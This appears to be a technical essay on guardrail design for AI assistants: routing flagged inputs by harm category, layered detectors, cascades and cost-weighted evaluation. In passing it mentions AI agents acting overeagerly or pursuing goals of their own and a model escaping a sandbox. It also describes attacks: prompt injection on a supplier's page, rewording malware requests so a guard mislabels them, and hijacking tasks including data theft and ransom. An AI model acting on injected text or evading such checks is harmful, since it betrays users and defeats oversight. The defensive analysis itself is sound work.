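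All of this assumes label shift, which *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) defines as a change in how common each category is while the inputs within each category still look the same. Under this assumption, a limit on the error rate within a true category, such as Rava and Gang's guarantee, still holds without correction, because that rate doesn't depend on how common the category is.

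New kinds of attack can violate the assumption. *Conf-Guard* tested its guard on attack strategies missing from the calibration data, and the guard still met its target in most cases, but not all. Rahman and colleagues found that after the attacks changed form, a simpler defence with a fixed threshold let through 4.8% on average, above the limit of 2%. Recalibrating their own method on labelled examples of the new attacks kept it within the limit. But the detector could barely recognise those attacks, so the system had to block or change 84% of harmless fields.

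### Attackers who benefit from the wrong category

Attackers may also aim for a particular category. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) studies the general problem, in which people who know how a classifier works change their input to get the label they prefer. An attacker prefers the label whose response does least to stop the attack. Someone who wants malware, for example, would rather have the request labeled as injection, which locks the tools, than have it refused.

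The average cost on past data can therefore understate the risk. In the invented confusion matrix, the guard recognises 48 of 60 jailbreaks, labels six as injections and misses six. With the costs for harmful requests, the average is 7 points per jailbreak. If half of the malicious users learned to get the injection label every time, and the guard treated the rest as before, the average would rise to 18.5 points with the same guard and the same number of attacks.

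The company can use the cost table to estimate the worst case for sending a harmful input to the wrong harm category. For each kind of attack, this is the highest cost among the responses that the router uses for harmful inputs. If the router refuses harmful requests, locks the tools for injections and sandboxes hostile code, the highest cost is 35 points for a harmful request, 25 for an injection and 20 for hostile code. Missed detections can have even higher costs.

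Planning for the worst case makes more sense here than when experts disagree, because a skilled attacker will look for the worst case. But many attackers, like those behind the crude attempts at data theft that Google found, aren't skilled, and for them the measured error rates may be about right. The company could calculate the expected cost under several assumptions about the share of attackers who adapt, and check whether the best response changes. The usual approach in strategic classification is to train the classifier on inputs as they would look after people had adapted to it. This requires a model of what attackers know and can change, which may be wrong.

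## Designing the system so that a wrong category does little damage

The methods so far improve the choice among a fixed set of responses. A designer can also change the responses so that a wrong choice does less damage. The simplest way is to use the same response for every harm category.

### One response for everything

If a system refuses everything it flags, a wrong category can make the records inaccurate but doesn't change what happens to the input. Such a system is also easy to test, because the company only has to check that flagged inputs are refused. A company that handles each of GuardZoo's 15 categories differently should know what happens in each of the 210 ways to mistake one category for another.

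In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, instead of the user, approves the agent's riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it has made an honest mistake, a prompt injection has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The classifier blocks the action in all four cases, so it doesn't have to identify which one applies. It isn't given the pages and files the agent has read. If the agent posts passwords to an outside address, the user almost certainly didn't want that, whether or not a page told the agent to do it.

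The main objection to a single strict response is that it blocks legitimate work and handles some attacks poorly. The table below applies the invented costs to the 116 inputs that the guard flagged in the confusion matrix near the start, and counts jailbreaks as harmful requests. Routing here means refusing jailbreaks and locking the tools in response to injections.

| Policy | 30 false alarms | 54 jailbreaks | 32 injections | Total cost |
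|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything flagged | 120 | 0 | 480 | 600 |
| Route by assigned category | 100 | 180 | 180 | 460 |
| Route with no wrong categories | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Routing saves 140 points compared with refusing everything, even when 18 inputs get the wrong category. But if the guard labelled 11 of the 60 jailbreaks as injections instead of 6, refusing everything would be better, and malicious users who learned how to get their jailbreaks labelled as injections could easily push the number that high.

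Strictness can also lead users to turn the safeguard off. Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code prompted users to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had bypassed these prompts or turned them off for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

A single strict response is better when the harm could be catastrophic and the blocked work can wait, which was roughly Anthropic's reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. It also makes sense when the guard can't tell the categories apart, or when the response disrupts little. A block in auto mode stops one action, and Claude usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically means one retry, whereas refusing the worker's whole request leaves her without the price comparison.

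Routing is worthwhile when attacks need very different responses and the guard can distinguish them reasonably well. A bare refusal isn't the cautious option for someone who is thinking about suicide.

### Restrictions that are always on

Some protections work even when a guard detects nothing. Under the principle of least privilege, an assistant gets only the access that its task requires. The worker's price comparison requires reading one web page and one old order. If the assistant couldn't send mail during that task, the hidden line couldn't make it forward any. Gusto, one of the companies in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, sends its agents' tool traffic through a controlled proxy, so the agents already have narrow permissions before auto mode checks an action.

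The drawback of always-on restrictions is that they inconvenience every user, including the great majority who never meet an attack, so the inconvenience per use has to be very small. In the invented table, sandboxing a benign input loses 1 point and allowing hostile code loses 50. Without a detector, sandboxing every script would therefore be worthwhile only if more than about one script in 50 were hostile. If engineers cut the delay from five minutes to ten seconds, one in 1,500 would be enough.

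They also need upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Users also loosen restrictions over time. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules effectively allowed any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is on.

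A capable model may also escape a sandbox. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the host. A sandbox still helps against the supplier's script, which is an ordinary password stealer, but it protects less well against an agent with Astra's abilities.

### Detectors whose responses add up

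Separate detectors can each trigger their own response, while a guard that must pick one category also has to pick one response. In auto mode, one detector scans what Claude reads and adds a warning to the conversation if the text looks like an injection. The classifier checks actions whether or not that warning appeared. OpenAI also places several barriers along the path to severe harm in GPT-5.6, including blocks on unsafe output and a search for patterns across conversations.

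With this arrangement, one detector's mistake doesn't cancel another's response. If the jailbreak detector wrongly fires on the supplier's page, the injection detector can still trigger its removal.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. This is only weak evidence for auto mode's layers, because Anthropic's latest models already resisted nearly all attempts without the extra safeguards, when the average success rate was 0.09%.

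False alarms also add up. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards around older open models. They set each adjustable detector to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. On harmless prompts meant to test for excessive refusals, the stack refused 83%, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each layer separately. Adding detectors is therefore much easier to justify when each one triggers a mild response, such as a warning or the loss of one tool, than when any of them can refuse the whole request.

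### A combined response for the supplier's page

The office assistant could use one response to give some protection against all three kinds of harm. It would quarantine the supplier's page, lock the tools, and check the content of its answer before the worker sees it. She would get an answer based only on last month's order, with a note that the assistant has set the page aside. The costs below are invented, like the rest of the table, and the probabilities are the ones already used for her conversation.

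| True category | What goes wrong | Cost | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | She does the comparison by hand (4) and reads a partial answer first (1) | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Harmful request | One harmful answer in 40 passes the content check | 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Injected instruction | She does the comparison by hand | 4 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Hostile code | She loses the spreadsheet (4) and may still run the script herself (4) | 8 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

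The combined response has an expected cost of 3.8 points, compared with 5.9 for human review and 8.65 for refusing. It isn't ideal for any category, and for a benign input it is even worse than a refusal. Its expected cost is low because its cost never exceeds 8 points, whereas sandboxing a harmful request has a cost of 35.

In this case, the combined response beats human review only if the content check stops more than 80% of harmful answers.

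The category matters less often when the combined response is available. Suppose an input must be either a harmful request or an injection. Locking the tools alone is better only if the guard's probability for an injection is above 88%, and refusing is better only if its probability for a harmful request is above about 92%. Otherwise, the combined response is better than either. If the company used it for all 116 flagged inputs in the earlier table, the total cost would be 332 points, compared with 460 for routing by the guard's labels.

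### Grouping categories and choosing a default

Categories that lead to the same response can share a group for routing. Auto mode has more than twenty default block rules, covering things like deleting cloud storage and disabling logs. Breaking any of them leads to the same denial, so it makes almost no difference if the classifier cites the wrong one. Sending private data to an outside destination is an exception. The classifier is meant never to approve it, even at the user's request, so confusing it with another category does matter.

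If the router treated bullying and harassment as one group, the 26 confusions between them that Fetouh and colleagues counted would not affect users. The company could still store the finer label for its statistics. But the group may stay in place after the reason for it is gone. If the company later adds a support line for victims of harassment, the router will need to distinguish the two again.

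Some inputs will remain ambiguous. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) proposes a general rule for language models that could suit a guard. At each stage, a model keeps every label that is still plausible. The system accepts the answer only if exactly one label remains, and otherwise passes the input to a stronger model. If each of K stages has an error allowance of α, the true label is in the final set with probability at least 1 − Kα. With two stages and an allowance of 2% each, that probability is at least 96%.

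A guard could sometimes stop narrowing the set while it still contains several labels. If those labels all lead to the same response, the router can use it. If they don't, the router needs a default that is tolerable for every label in the set, such as the combined response. An attacker may try to reach the default, so the company should test it as thoroughly as any other response.

Asking the user is a popular default, but the questions should be rare enough that users read them, because people answer poorly when asked often. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment, 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among the ordinary requests for approval in a coding session. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Turan had to assume how quickly reviewers tire; in this experiment, the share refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or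 more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but real users also approve 97% of permission prompts.

### Responses that can be undone

A wrong response does less harm if someone can reverse it. The assistant can quarantine the supplier's page instead of deleting it, and hold an outgoing email for ten minutes instead of sending it at once. The company can suspend an account's access to one tool instead of closing the account. If a reviewer finds that the guard confused an injection with a jailbreak, the company can restore the page and clear the worker's record.

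Auto mode uses the same idea to decide which actions need checking. Claude can edit files inside the project without a classifier's approval because the user can review the changes through version control. Before Claude runs a command that would discard unsaved work, the classifier checks what would be lost. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval, which limits how long a mistaken classifier can obstruct the work.

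Some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a password or releasing working malware. Holding mail for ten minutes also achieves little unless a person reviews it or a second check runs during that time.

### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

Running a strong guard on every input takes a lot of compute, so many systems use a cascade, in which a lighter classifier screens every input and passes some to the strong guard. In the usual design, a flag from the first classifier only leads to another check, so that classifier can be oversensitive without causing many refusals.

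*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to keep a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a tiny classifier that runs on the model's activations, monitors every conversation and adds almost no computation. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness.

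Google's version, for cyber misuse, uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends all other inputs to a language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the thresholds by weighting some errors more heavily than others. Flagging ordinary harmless traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack, because attacks are so rare, and 25 times as much as flagging a harmless question about security.

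Two other cascades did less well. *CT0* (2026) pairs a fast check with a slower judge. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) puts a pattern filter and a word-based classifier in front of a small neural model. The table compares each cascade with the stronger check from the same paper, run on every input.

| Cascade | Share sent to the stronger check | Result of the cascade | Stronger check alone | Time or cost |
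|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 5.5% | 0.005 serious weaknesses per 1,000 attacks | 0.009 | About 1/40 of the computation |
| Kramár and colleagues | About 8% | Weighted error below 2.04% | 2.04% | About 1/50 of the cost |
| *CT0* | About 34% | Caught 94.4% of harmful requests | 96.7% on a smaller sample | First check takes 8 ms |
| Majhi and colleagues, familiar attacks | 1.9% | F1 of 91.1% | 96.0% | 33 ms, compared with 24 ms |
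| Majhi and colleagues, unfamiliar attacks | 20.3% | F1 of 57.3% | 98.1% | 43 ms, compared with 24 ms |

The gain in the Google study is uncertain because the error bars are wide. In *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a 2-billion-parameter guard passed the inputs it was unsure about to an 8-billion-parameter one, which cut the cost by 55% and kept accuracy within one percentage point of the larger guard's.

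A cascade fails when the first classifier is confidently wrong. In the tests on unfamiliar attacks, the word-based classifier labeled 72% of them benign so confidently that they never reached the neural model. The cascade was cheaper than the neural model alone, but it was slower because the word-based classifier took longer to run. On familiar attacks, most of the loss appeared when Majhi and colleagues added the pattern filter, which settled 18% of the inputs by itself.

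In auto mode, the second stage re-examines only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed. Anthropic found that the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of real actions, but the share of dangerous overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so the 17% figure is rough. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

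Deferral can also make a guard look better than it is. *UniGuard* warns that a badly calibrated guard may score well on the cases it keeps because it defers all but a few easy ones.

All of these cascades are designed to detect harm, and none of the results show how often the stronger check corrects a category. For routing, the company could escalate inputs whose most likely categories need different responses, and skip escalation when those categories need the same response, even if the guard's confidence is low.

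### Shared blind spots

If two guards each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to expect that together they miss 1%. This holds only if their errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two checks on the same input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If ρ is zero, only the product p₁p₂ remains.

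Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different guards miss the same harmful actions, using 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% would have been missed by both, but 5.2% were, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%.

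Yang also calculates that two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. A judge from another vendor hardly helped, so buying guards from two companies may give less protection than it seems to.

Improving one layer can also fail to improve the whole stack. Yang's new rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but three judges together already caught everything the new rules caught. The rules also missed 53% of attacks in a cloud-focused collection they were not written for. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the guards.

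The overlap arises partly because some cases are hard for any system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a recent repeat with twelve language models, where a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Guards also share weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues tested 13 guard set-ups on an older model, one automated multi-turn attack succeeded at least 85% of the time against 12 of them.

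The same problem probably affects categories. The invented guard labels 12 of 40 injections (30%) as jailbreaks. If a second guard made the same mistake equally often and independently, both would be wrong on about 4 of the 40. With a correlation of 0.43, both would be wrong on about 7. No study here has measured this correlation for categories, but two guards that both judge the wording of the supplier's page are likely to make the same mistake.

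A second check helps more if it uses different information from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier's errors overlapped less with those of their probe, which reads the model's activations, than with those of another classifier. For the supplier's page, the company could use the record of where the text came from, or a fixed rule that pauses any mail to an address that appears only in a fetched page. Neither depends on whether the hidden line sounds like a jailbreak.

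### The order of work

A designer should decide on the responses before drawing up the categories. For the office assistant, that means starting with the restrictions that can always be on. If scripts always run in a sandbox without passwords or a network connection, hostile code is contained even when the router doesn't recognise it, though a warning would still help if the worker might run the script herself. If the mail tool is available only for tasks that involve sending mail, many injections can do little damage.

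The designer should next build the default response for inputs that are harmful in some unclear way, test it against every kind of attack, and then look for cases where another response would be clearly better. Locking the tools is better when the guard rates an injection as nearly certain, because the worker still gets her price comparison, and refusing is better when the guard rates a harmful request as nearly certain. Self-harm needs its own category from the start because neither a refusal nor locked tools would help the person.

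Each of these distinctions then needs a test on labelled inputs. If the guard's confidence in an injection label is rarely high enough to justify locking only the tools, the router can drop that category and use the default. The security team can still record the injection label, as long as nobody suspends the worker's account because of a label that is often wrong.

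## Scoring errors between harm categories

A company choosing between two routers needs a score that gets worse when a router makes serious mistakes. The usual classifier scores often don't, because they count errors without weighting them by how serious they are.

### Two routers with the same accuracy

Suppose a company tests two routers, X and Y, for the office assistant on the same 1,000 harmful inputs. Both routers refuse harmful requests, lock the tools in response to injected instructions, and sandbox hostile code. Their results differ only in which inputs get the wrong response.

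| True category | Inputs | Router X | Router Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 500 | Refuses 500 | Refuses 350, locks tools for 150 |
| Injected instruction | 300 | Locks tools for 150, refuses 150 | Locks tools for 300 |
| Hostile code | 200 | Sandboxes 150, allows 50 | Sandboxes 150, allows 50 |

Both routers detect 95% of the harmful inputs and give 80% of them the right response. In the invented cost table, refusing an injected instruction costs 15 points, locking the tools on a harmful request costs 30, and allowing hostile code costs 50. The average costs per input are therefore

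X: (150 × 15 + 50 × 50) / 1,000 = 4.75

Y: (150 × 30 + 50 × 50) / 1,000 = 7.00

Y costs 47% more than X. Even if X mistook all 300 injections for harmful requests, which would lower its accuracy to 65%, it would cost only as much as Y does now.

A company that used macro F1 would choose Y. The F1 for a category is twice the number of correct labels, divided by the number of inputs in the category plus the number of inputs that received its label.

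| Category | F1, router X | F1, router Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.870 | 0.824 |
| Injected instruction | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Hostile code | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Average (macro F1) | 0.798 | 0.827 |

X scores badly on macro F1 because its 150 errors are half of a small category, while Y's 150 are 30% of a large one. Macro F1 gives every category the same weight and does not measure what happens to the inputs after classification.

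### Normalised cost

A cost of 4.75 points is hard to judge on its own. Ferrer suggests dividing it by the cost of the best system that makes the same decision for every input. If the result is above 1, the company would do better to always make that decision than to use its current system.

To judge only the routing, the company can keep the guard's detection and ignore the category. Every flagged input then gets the same response, and the same 50 pieces of hostile code still get through. The two obvious baselines are

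refuse everything flagged: (300 × 15 + 150 × 10 + 50 × 50) / 1,000 = 8.50

review everything flagged: (950 × 6 + 50 × 50) / 1,000 = 8.20

Reviewing every flagged input costs slightly less, so it is the baseline. The normalised cost is 4.75/8.20 = 0.58 for X and 7.00/8.20 = 0.85 for Y. A value above 1 would mean that the company would lose less by ignoring the categories and sending every flagged input to a reviewer. Y would reach 1 if it locked the tools on 190 harmful requests instead of 150.

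The result depends on which responses the company has. The combined response from the previous section (quarantine the page, lock the tools and check the answer) costs 1 point for a harmful request, 4 for an injection and 8 for hostile code. Using it for every flagged input would cost an average of 5.40 points. Relative to that baseline, X scores 0.88 and Y scores 1.30, so a company that has the combined response would do better to use it for every flagged input than to rely on Y's categories.

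Y would score badly against Ferrer's original baseline even without the combined response. That baseline would send all 1,000 inputs to review, flagged or not, at a cost of 6.00 per input, which would give Y a score of 1.17. But the baseline is unfairly strong when the test has no benign inputs, because reviewing everything catches the 50 missed pieces of code and wastes no time on harmless messages.

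A score above 1 can happen in practice, as it did in the 1999 intrusion-detection contest. Based on Elkan's published figures, the winner had a normalised cost of about 0.45 and the last-placed entry about 1.8, where 1 is the cost of labelling every connection a denial-of-service attack.

### What the other measures hide

The table below gives the two routers' results on several common measures. For every measure except the last two, higher is better.

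| Measure | Router X | Router Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Micro F1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Macro recall | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Weighted kappa, using the cost table | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Average severity of a mistake, using a tree of categories | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost per input | 4.75 | 7.00 |

The recall for a category is the share of its inputs that get the right label. X has a recall of 100% for harmful requests, 50% for injections and 75% for hostile code, while Y has 70%, 100% and 75%. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) recommends publishing these figures when there are only a few categories, because they still apply if the mix of inputs changes. But recall doesn't show which wrong labels the other inputs got. If X had sandboxed the 150 injections instead of refusing them, its recall would be the same, but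 its cost would rise from 4.75 to 6.25.

**Micro and macro F1.** Micro F1 pools the counts from all categories before calculating a single score. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that it equals accuracy when every input has one true label and one assigned label. Micro F1 is 0.82 here because the pool leaves out the label "benign". The guide also gives an example in which micro F1 is 80% but one category has a recall of only 50%. Macro F1 makes such a weakness easier to see, but the weak category may be the one where errors do little harm, as it is for X.

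There are also two formulas called macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the categories, and the other calculates F1 from the average precision and average recall. Opitz notes that they can differ by as much as 0.5. X scores 0.828 by the second formula, so a company that compared this with Y's 0.827 by the first would think the two routers were equally good. Opitz also looked at 42 language processing competitions. About three quarters gave no real argument for their choice of measure, and fewer than a quarter printed the formula.

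**Kappa.** Kappa measures how much better than chance two sets of labels agree. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) points out that it is a measure of agreement between annotators, not of how well a classifier does a task. A weighted version can include the cost table:

weighted kappa = 1 − (router's cost) / (cost of choosing at random)

Here "at random" means using each response as often as the router does, but on randomly chosen inputs. X scores better than Y, but the gap is small because each router has its own baseline. Y locks the tools for 45% of inputs, so its random baseline has a cost of about 17.0 points per input, compared with 13.2 for X's. Y therefore gets credit for beating a worse baseline. Normalised cost avoids this by using the same baseline for both. Opitz also shows that ordinary kappa sometimes rises when a classifier makes more errors.

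**Hierarchical scores** arrange the categories in a tree and treat a mistake as worse the further apart the true and assigned categories are. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) measures the distance by how far up the tree the two categories' branches meet, and averages this over all mistakes. For a self-driving car, mistaking a car for a bus would then count as a milder error than mistaking it for a lamppost.

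The distance between two categories is the same in both directions, so X and Y get the same score whatever the tree looks like. Suppose confusing a request with an injection counts as 1 and missing hostile code counts as 3. Both routers then average 1.5 per mistake. If X made another 100 mistakes between requests and injections, its average would fall to 1.33, which looks like an improvement. In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) found this problem in real image classifiers. Some models designed to make milder mistakes had lowered their average mostly by adding mild mistakes rather than by making fewer severe ones.

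Averaging over all inputs instead of only over mistakes would fix this. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) objects that this average doesn't isolate severity, because it favours models that make fewer mistakes. Expected cost also favours those models, but that is an advantage for a router because the company cares about the total damage.

Tree distances are also a poor substitute for costs when choosing a response. Karthik and colleagues prove that if a category's probability is above 50%, using tree distances as costs will always select that category. In the worker's conversation, however, refusing was better than locking the tools even though the probability of an injection was 52%.

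Proper scoring rules evaluate the guard's probabilities instead of its labels, and a guard gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared differences between the guard's probabilities and the actual outcome, which is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. Such scores can reveal overconfidence that a count of correct labels would miss, but the common ones don't penalize confusing some pairs of categories more than others.

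Suppose an input contains an injection. One guard gives a 60% probability to injection and 40% to a harmful request, while another gives 60% to injection and 40% to hostile code. Both forecasts have a Brier score of 0.32. If no reviewer is free, the expected-cost rule leads to a refusal with the first guard, which costs 15 points, and to locked tools with the second, which costs nothing.

The company can avoid this by using its own cost table. Ferrer explains that the average cost of the decisions made from a guard's probabilities is also an expected proper score. Guards that return only a label can't be scored this way, so Kang and colleagues left out measures that need probabilities.

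### Labelling the test inputs

When annotators label inputs for testing a router, they should record the response each input needs as well as its harm category. If they disagree about the response, the company can keep the disagreement in the data. For an input that 60% of annotators call a harmful request and 40% call an injection, the penalty would be 6 points for refusing and 18 for locking the tools.

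Annotators should also be able to choose several categories. However, the usual scores for multiple labels ignore how serious each error is, a problem *MedTric* describes in medical diagnosis. One common score divides the number of correctly assigned labels by the number of labels that are true, assigned or both. For a patient with three conditions, a system that misses one gets 0.67. A system that finds all three but adds two false ones gets only 0.60, although missing a condition could be far more dangerous. Another score, Hamming loss, treats a missing label and an extra one as equally bad.

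It is better to score a router on how its response handles the full set of harms in an input than on how many labels it misses. Suppose a page contains both an injection and hostile code, and the cost of each response is the larger of its costs for the two harms. A guard that names only the injection locks the tools, which costs 20 points. A guard that names only the hostile code uses the sandbox, which costs 25 points, although each guard misses one of the two labels.

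### Adding benign inputs and changing the mix

The comparison of X and Y leaves out benign inputs, which make up most real traffic. The company doesn't need to collect test inputs in their natural proportions. Ferrer writes the expected cost as

Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢ × Rᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ

where Pᵢ is how common category i is, Rᵢⱼ is the share of its inputs that get response j, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of that response. The company can measure Rᵢⱼ on a test set with plenty of rare attacks, then use the frequencies it expects in live traffic for Pᵢ.

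Suppose both routers refuse 2% of benign inputs and lock the tools for another 1%, and the mix of harmful inputs is the same as in the test.

| Share of traffic that is harmful | Cost of false alarms | Total, router X | Total, router Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.565 | 0.790 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 0.147 | 0.169 |

If only 1% of traffic is harmful, false alarms have a higher total cost than all the errors on harmful inputs with either router. Reducing false alarms might then be more useful than replacing Y with X.

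Which router is better depends on the mix of attacks. X mishandles half of the injections at 15 points each, or 7.5 points per injection. Y mishandles 30% of the harmful requests at 30 points each, or 9 points per request. Y is therefore better when injections are more than 1.2 times as common as harmful requests. In the test they were 0.6 times as common, so doubling the injections would make the routers equal.

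### What to publish

If a company publishes only an average cost, readers have to rely on the company's cost table. If it publishes the full confusion matrix, including a column for missed detections, readers can calculate the average using their own costs. The product manager in the earlier example put the cost of locking the tools on a harmful request at 10 points and the cost of refusing an injection at 25. With those costs, X would average 6.25 points per input and Y would average 4.00.

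The company can also say how far a cost would have to change to reverse the ranking. With the rest of the original table unchanged, Y is better only if locking the tools on a harmful request costs less than 15 points. The two experts who disagreed about this cost put it at 24 and 36, so both would choose X.

One drawback of a detailed matrix is that attackers can learn from it which labels are easy to get. A company worried about this could give the full matrix to outside evaluators and publish only a summary.

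The summary should include the costliest category as well as the average. For both routers, this is hostile code, at 12.5 points per input. The 50 missed pieces of code account for 53% of X's total cost, so X's team has more to gain from detecting hostile code than from telling injections and requests apart.

An average can also combine attacks that do very different amounts of damage. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Five injected tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to send the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The data theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage than the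 email, so CAISI recommends looking at the result for each task as well as the average.

### Testing the whole system

A confusion matrix shows which response the router chose, but not whether the response worked. CAISI counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's task. For the supplier's page, a similar test would check whether any mail left the mailbox, whether the worker got her price comparison, and what appeared on her account record.

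The test should continue after the first response, because some of the costs come later. Refusing an injection costs 15 points, 6 of which come from assuming that one retry in ten gets past the guard. Testers can check this assumption by rephrasing the worker's request with the page still in the conversation and counting how often the retry gets past. If three in ten do, the cost of refusing an injection rises from 15 points to 27, and X's cost rises from 4.75 to 6.55.

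*EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effects of a wrong category. Its guard for household robots takes an image and a proposed action, classifies the action as risky or not, assigns one of seven risk types and describes the hazard in words. The researchers gave the output of several guards to the models that plan a robot's actions, then checked whether the next action matched a safety plan written by people.

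| What the guard got right | Actions that matched the plan |
|---|---|
| Type of risk and hazard | 90.4% |
| Hazard only | 78.5% |
| Type of risk only | 58.6% |
| Neither | 28.4% |

In one example, a guard classified a kettle on a wet sink as a slipping risk instead of an electrical one, and the planner chose a generic response that left the electrical hazard in place.

These figures may overstate the effect of the guard's mistakes. The errors occurred naturally, so the scenes that confused the guard may also have been harder for the planners. The figures also measure agreement with the written plan, not whether an accident was avoided. Still, the planners did much better when only the type was wrong than when the description was wrong too. A router for an office assistant might likewise make fewer serious mistakes if the guard passed on a short description, such as "the page tells the assistant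 to forward mail", along with the category.

Testers should also adapt their attacks to the system. In one simulated workplace in CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, written for the model being tested, succeeded 81%. When testing a router, testers should try to get harmful inputs assigned to the wrong category as well as to avoid detection. For example, they could reword a request for malware until the guard classifies it as an injection.

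### How many cases a test needs

A test with no errors doesn't prove that errors are rare. If a router's true error rate is p, its chance of getting all n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A router with a 3% error rate would get all 100 cases right about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, an error-free test of 100 cases therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 3%.

It takes 299 cases without an error to rule out an error rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. BIPIA, the set that Datta and Rajasekar used to test for injections, has only 67 cases, so even a perfect result on it could not rule out an error rate as high as 4.4%.

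Whether a 3% error rate is acceptable depends on the loss from each error. If a router sandboxes 3% of harmful requests and loses 35 points each time, the average loss per harmful request rises by about 1 point. If the same share of some other attack led to a loss of 1,200 points each time, the average loss for that attack would rise by 36 points.

A small error rate is more serious when attackers can try repeatedly. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of being sent to the wrong category, the chance of at least one such error in 25 attempts is about 53%.

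The limits apply to each true category separately, so a guard with GuardZoo's 15 categories would need 1,500 harmful conversations to reach the 3% level. Near-copies of the same attack don't help much. The 1999 contest had 311,029 test connections, but only 77,291 were distinct. Elkan used the smaller number to estimate the uncertainty and found that the winner was clearly better than every entry except the second and third.

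Comparing two routers usually takes fewer cases than ruling out a rare error, especially if both are tested on the same inputs. The difference of 2.25 points between X and Y has a standard error of about 0.4, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 inputs, the standard error would be about 1.3, and the company couldn't be confident that X was better.

### What current benchmarks report

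Many benchmarks for guards score only the decision between safe and unsafe, even when the guard also names a category. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guards on 7,232 prompts and converts each answer to "safe" or "unsafe". At least one of the guards had instructions to list the violated categories from a set of 23, but the benchmark does not score them. Artificial Analysis says that the best guard depends on how much a miss or a refusal harms the product. The choice also depends on how much a wrong category harms it.

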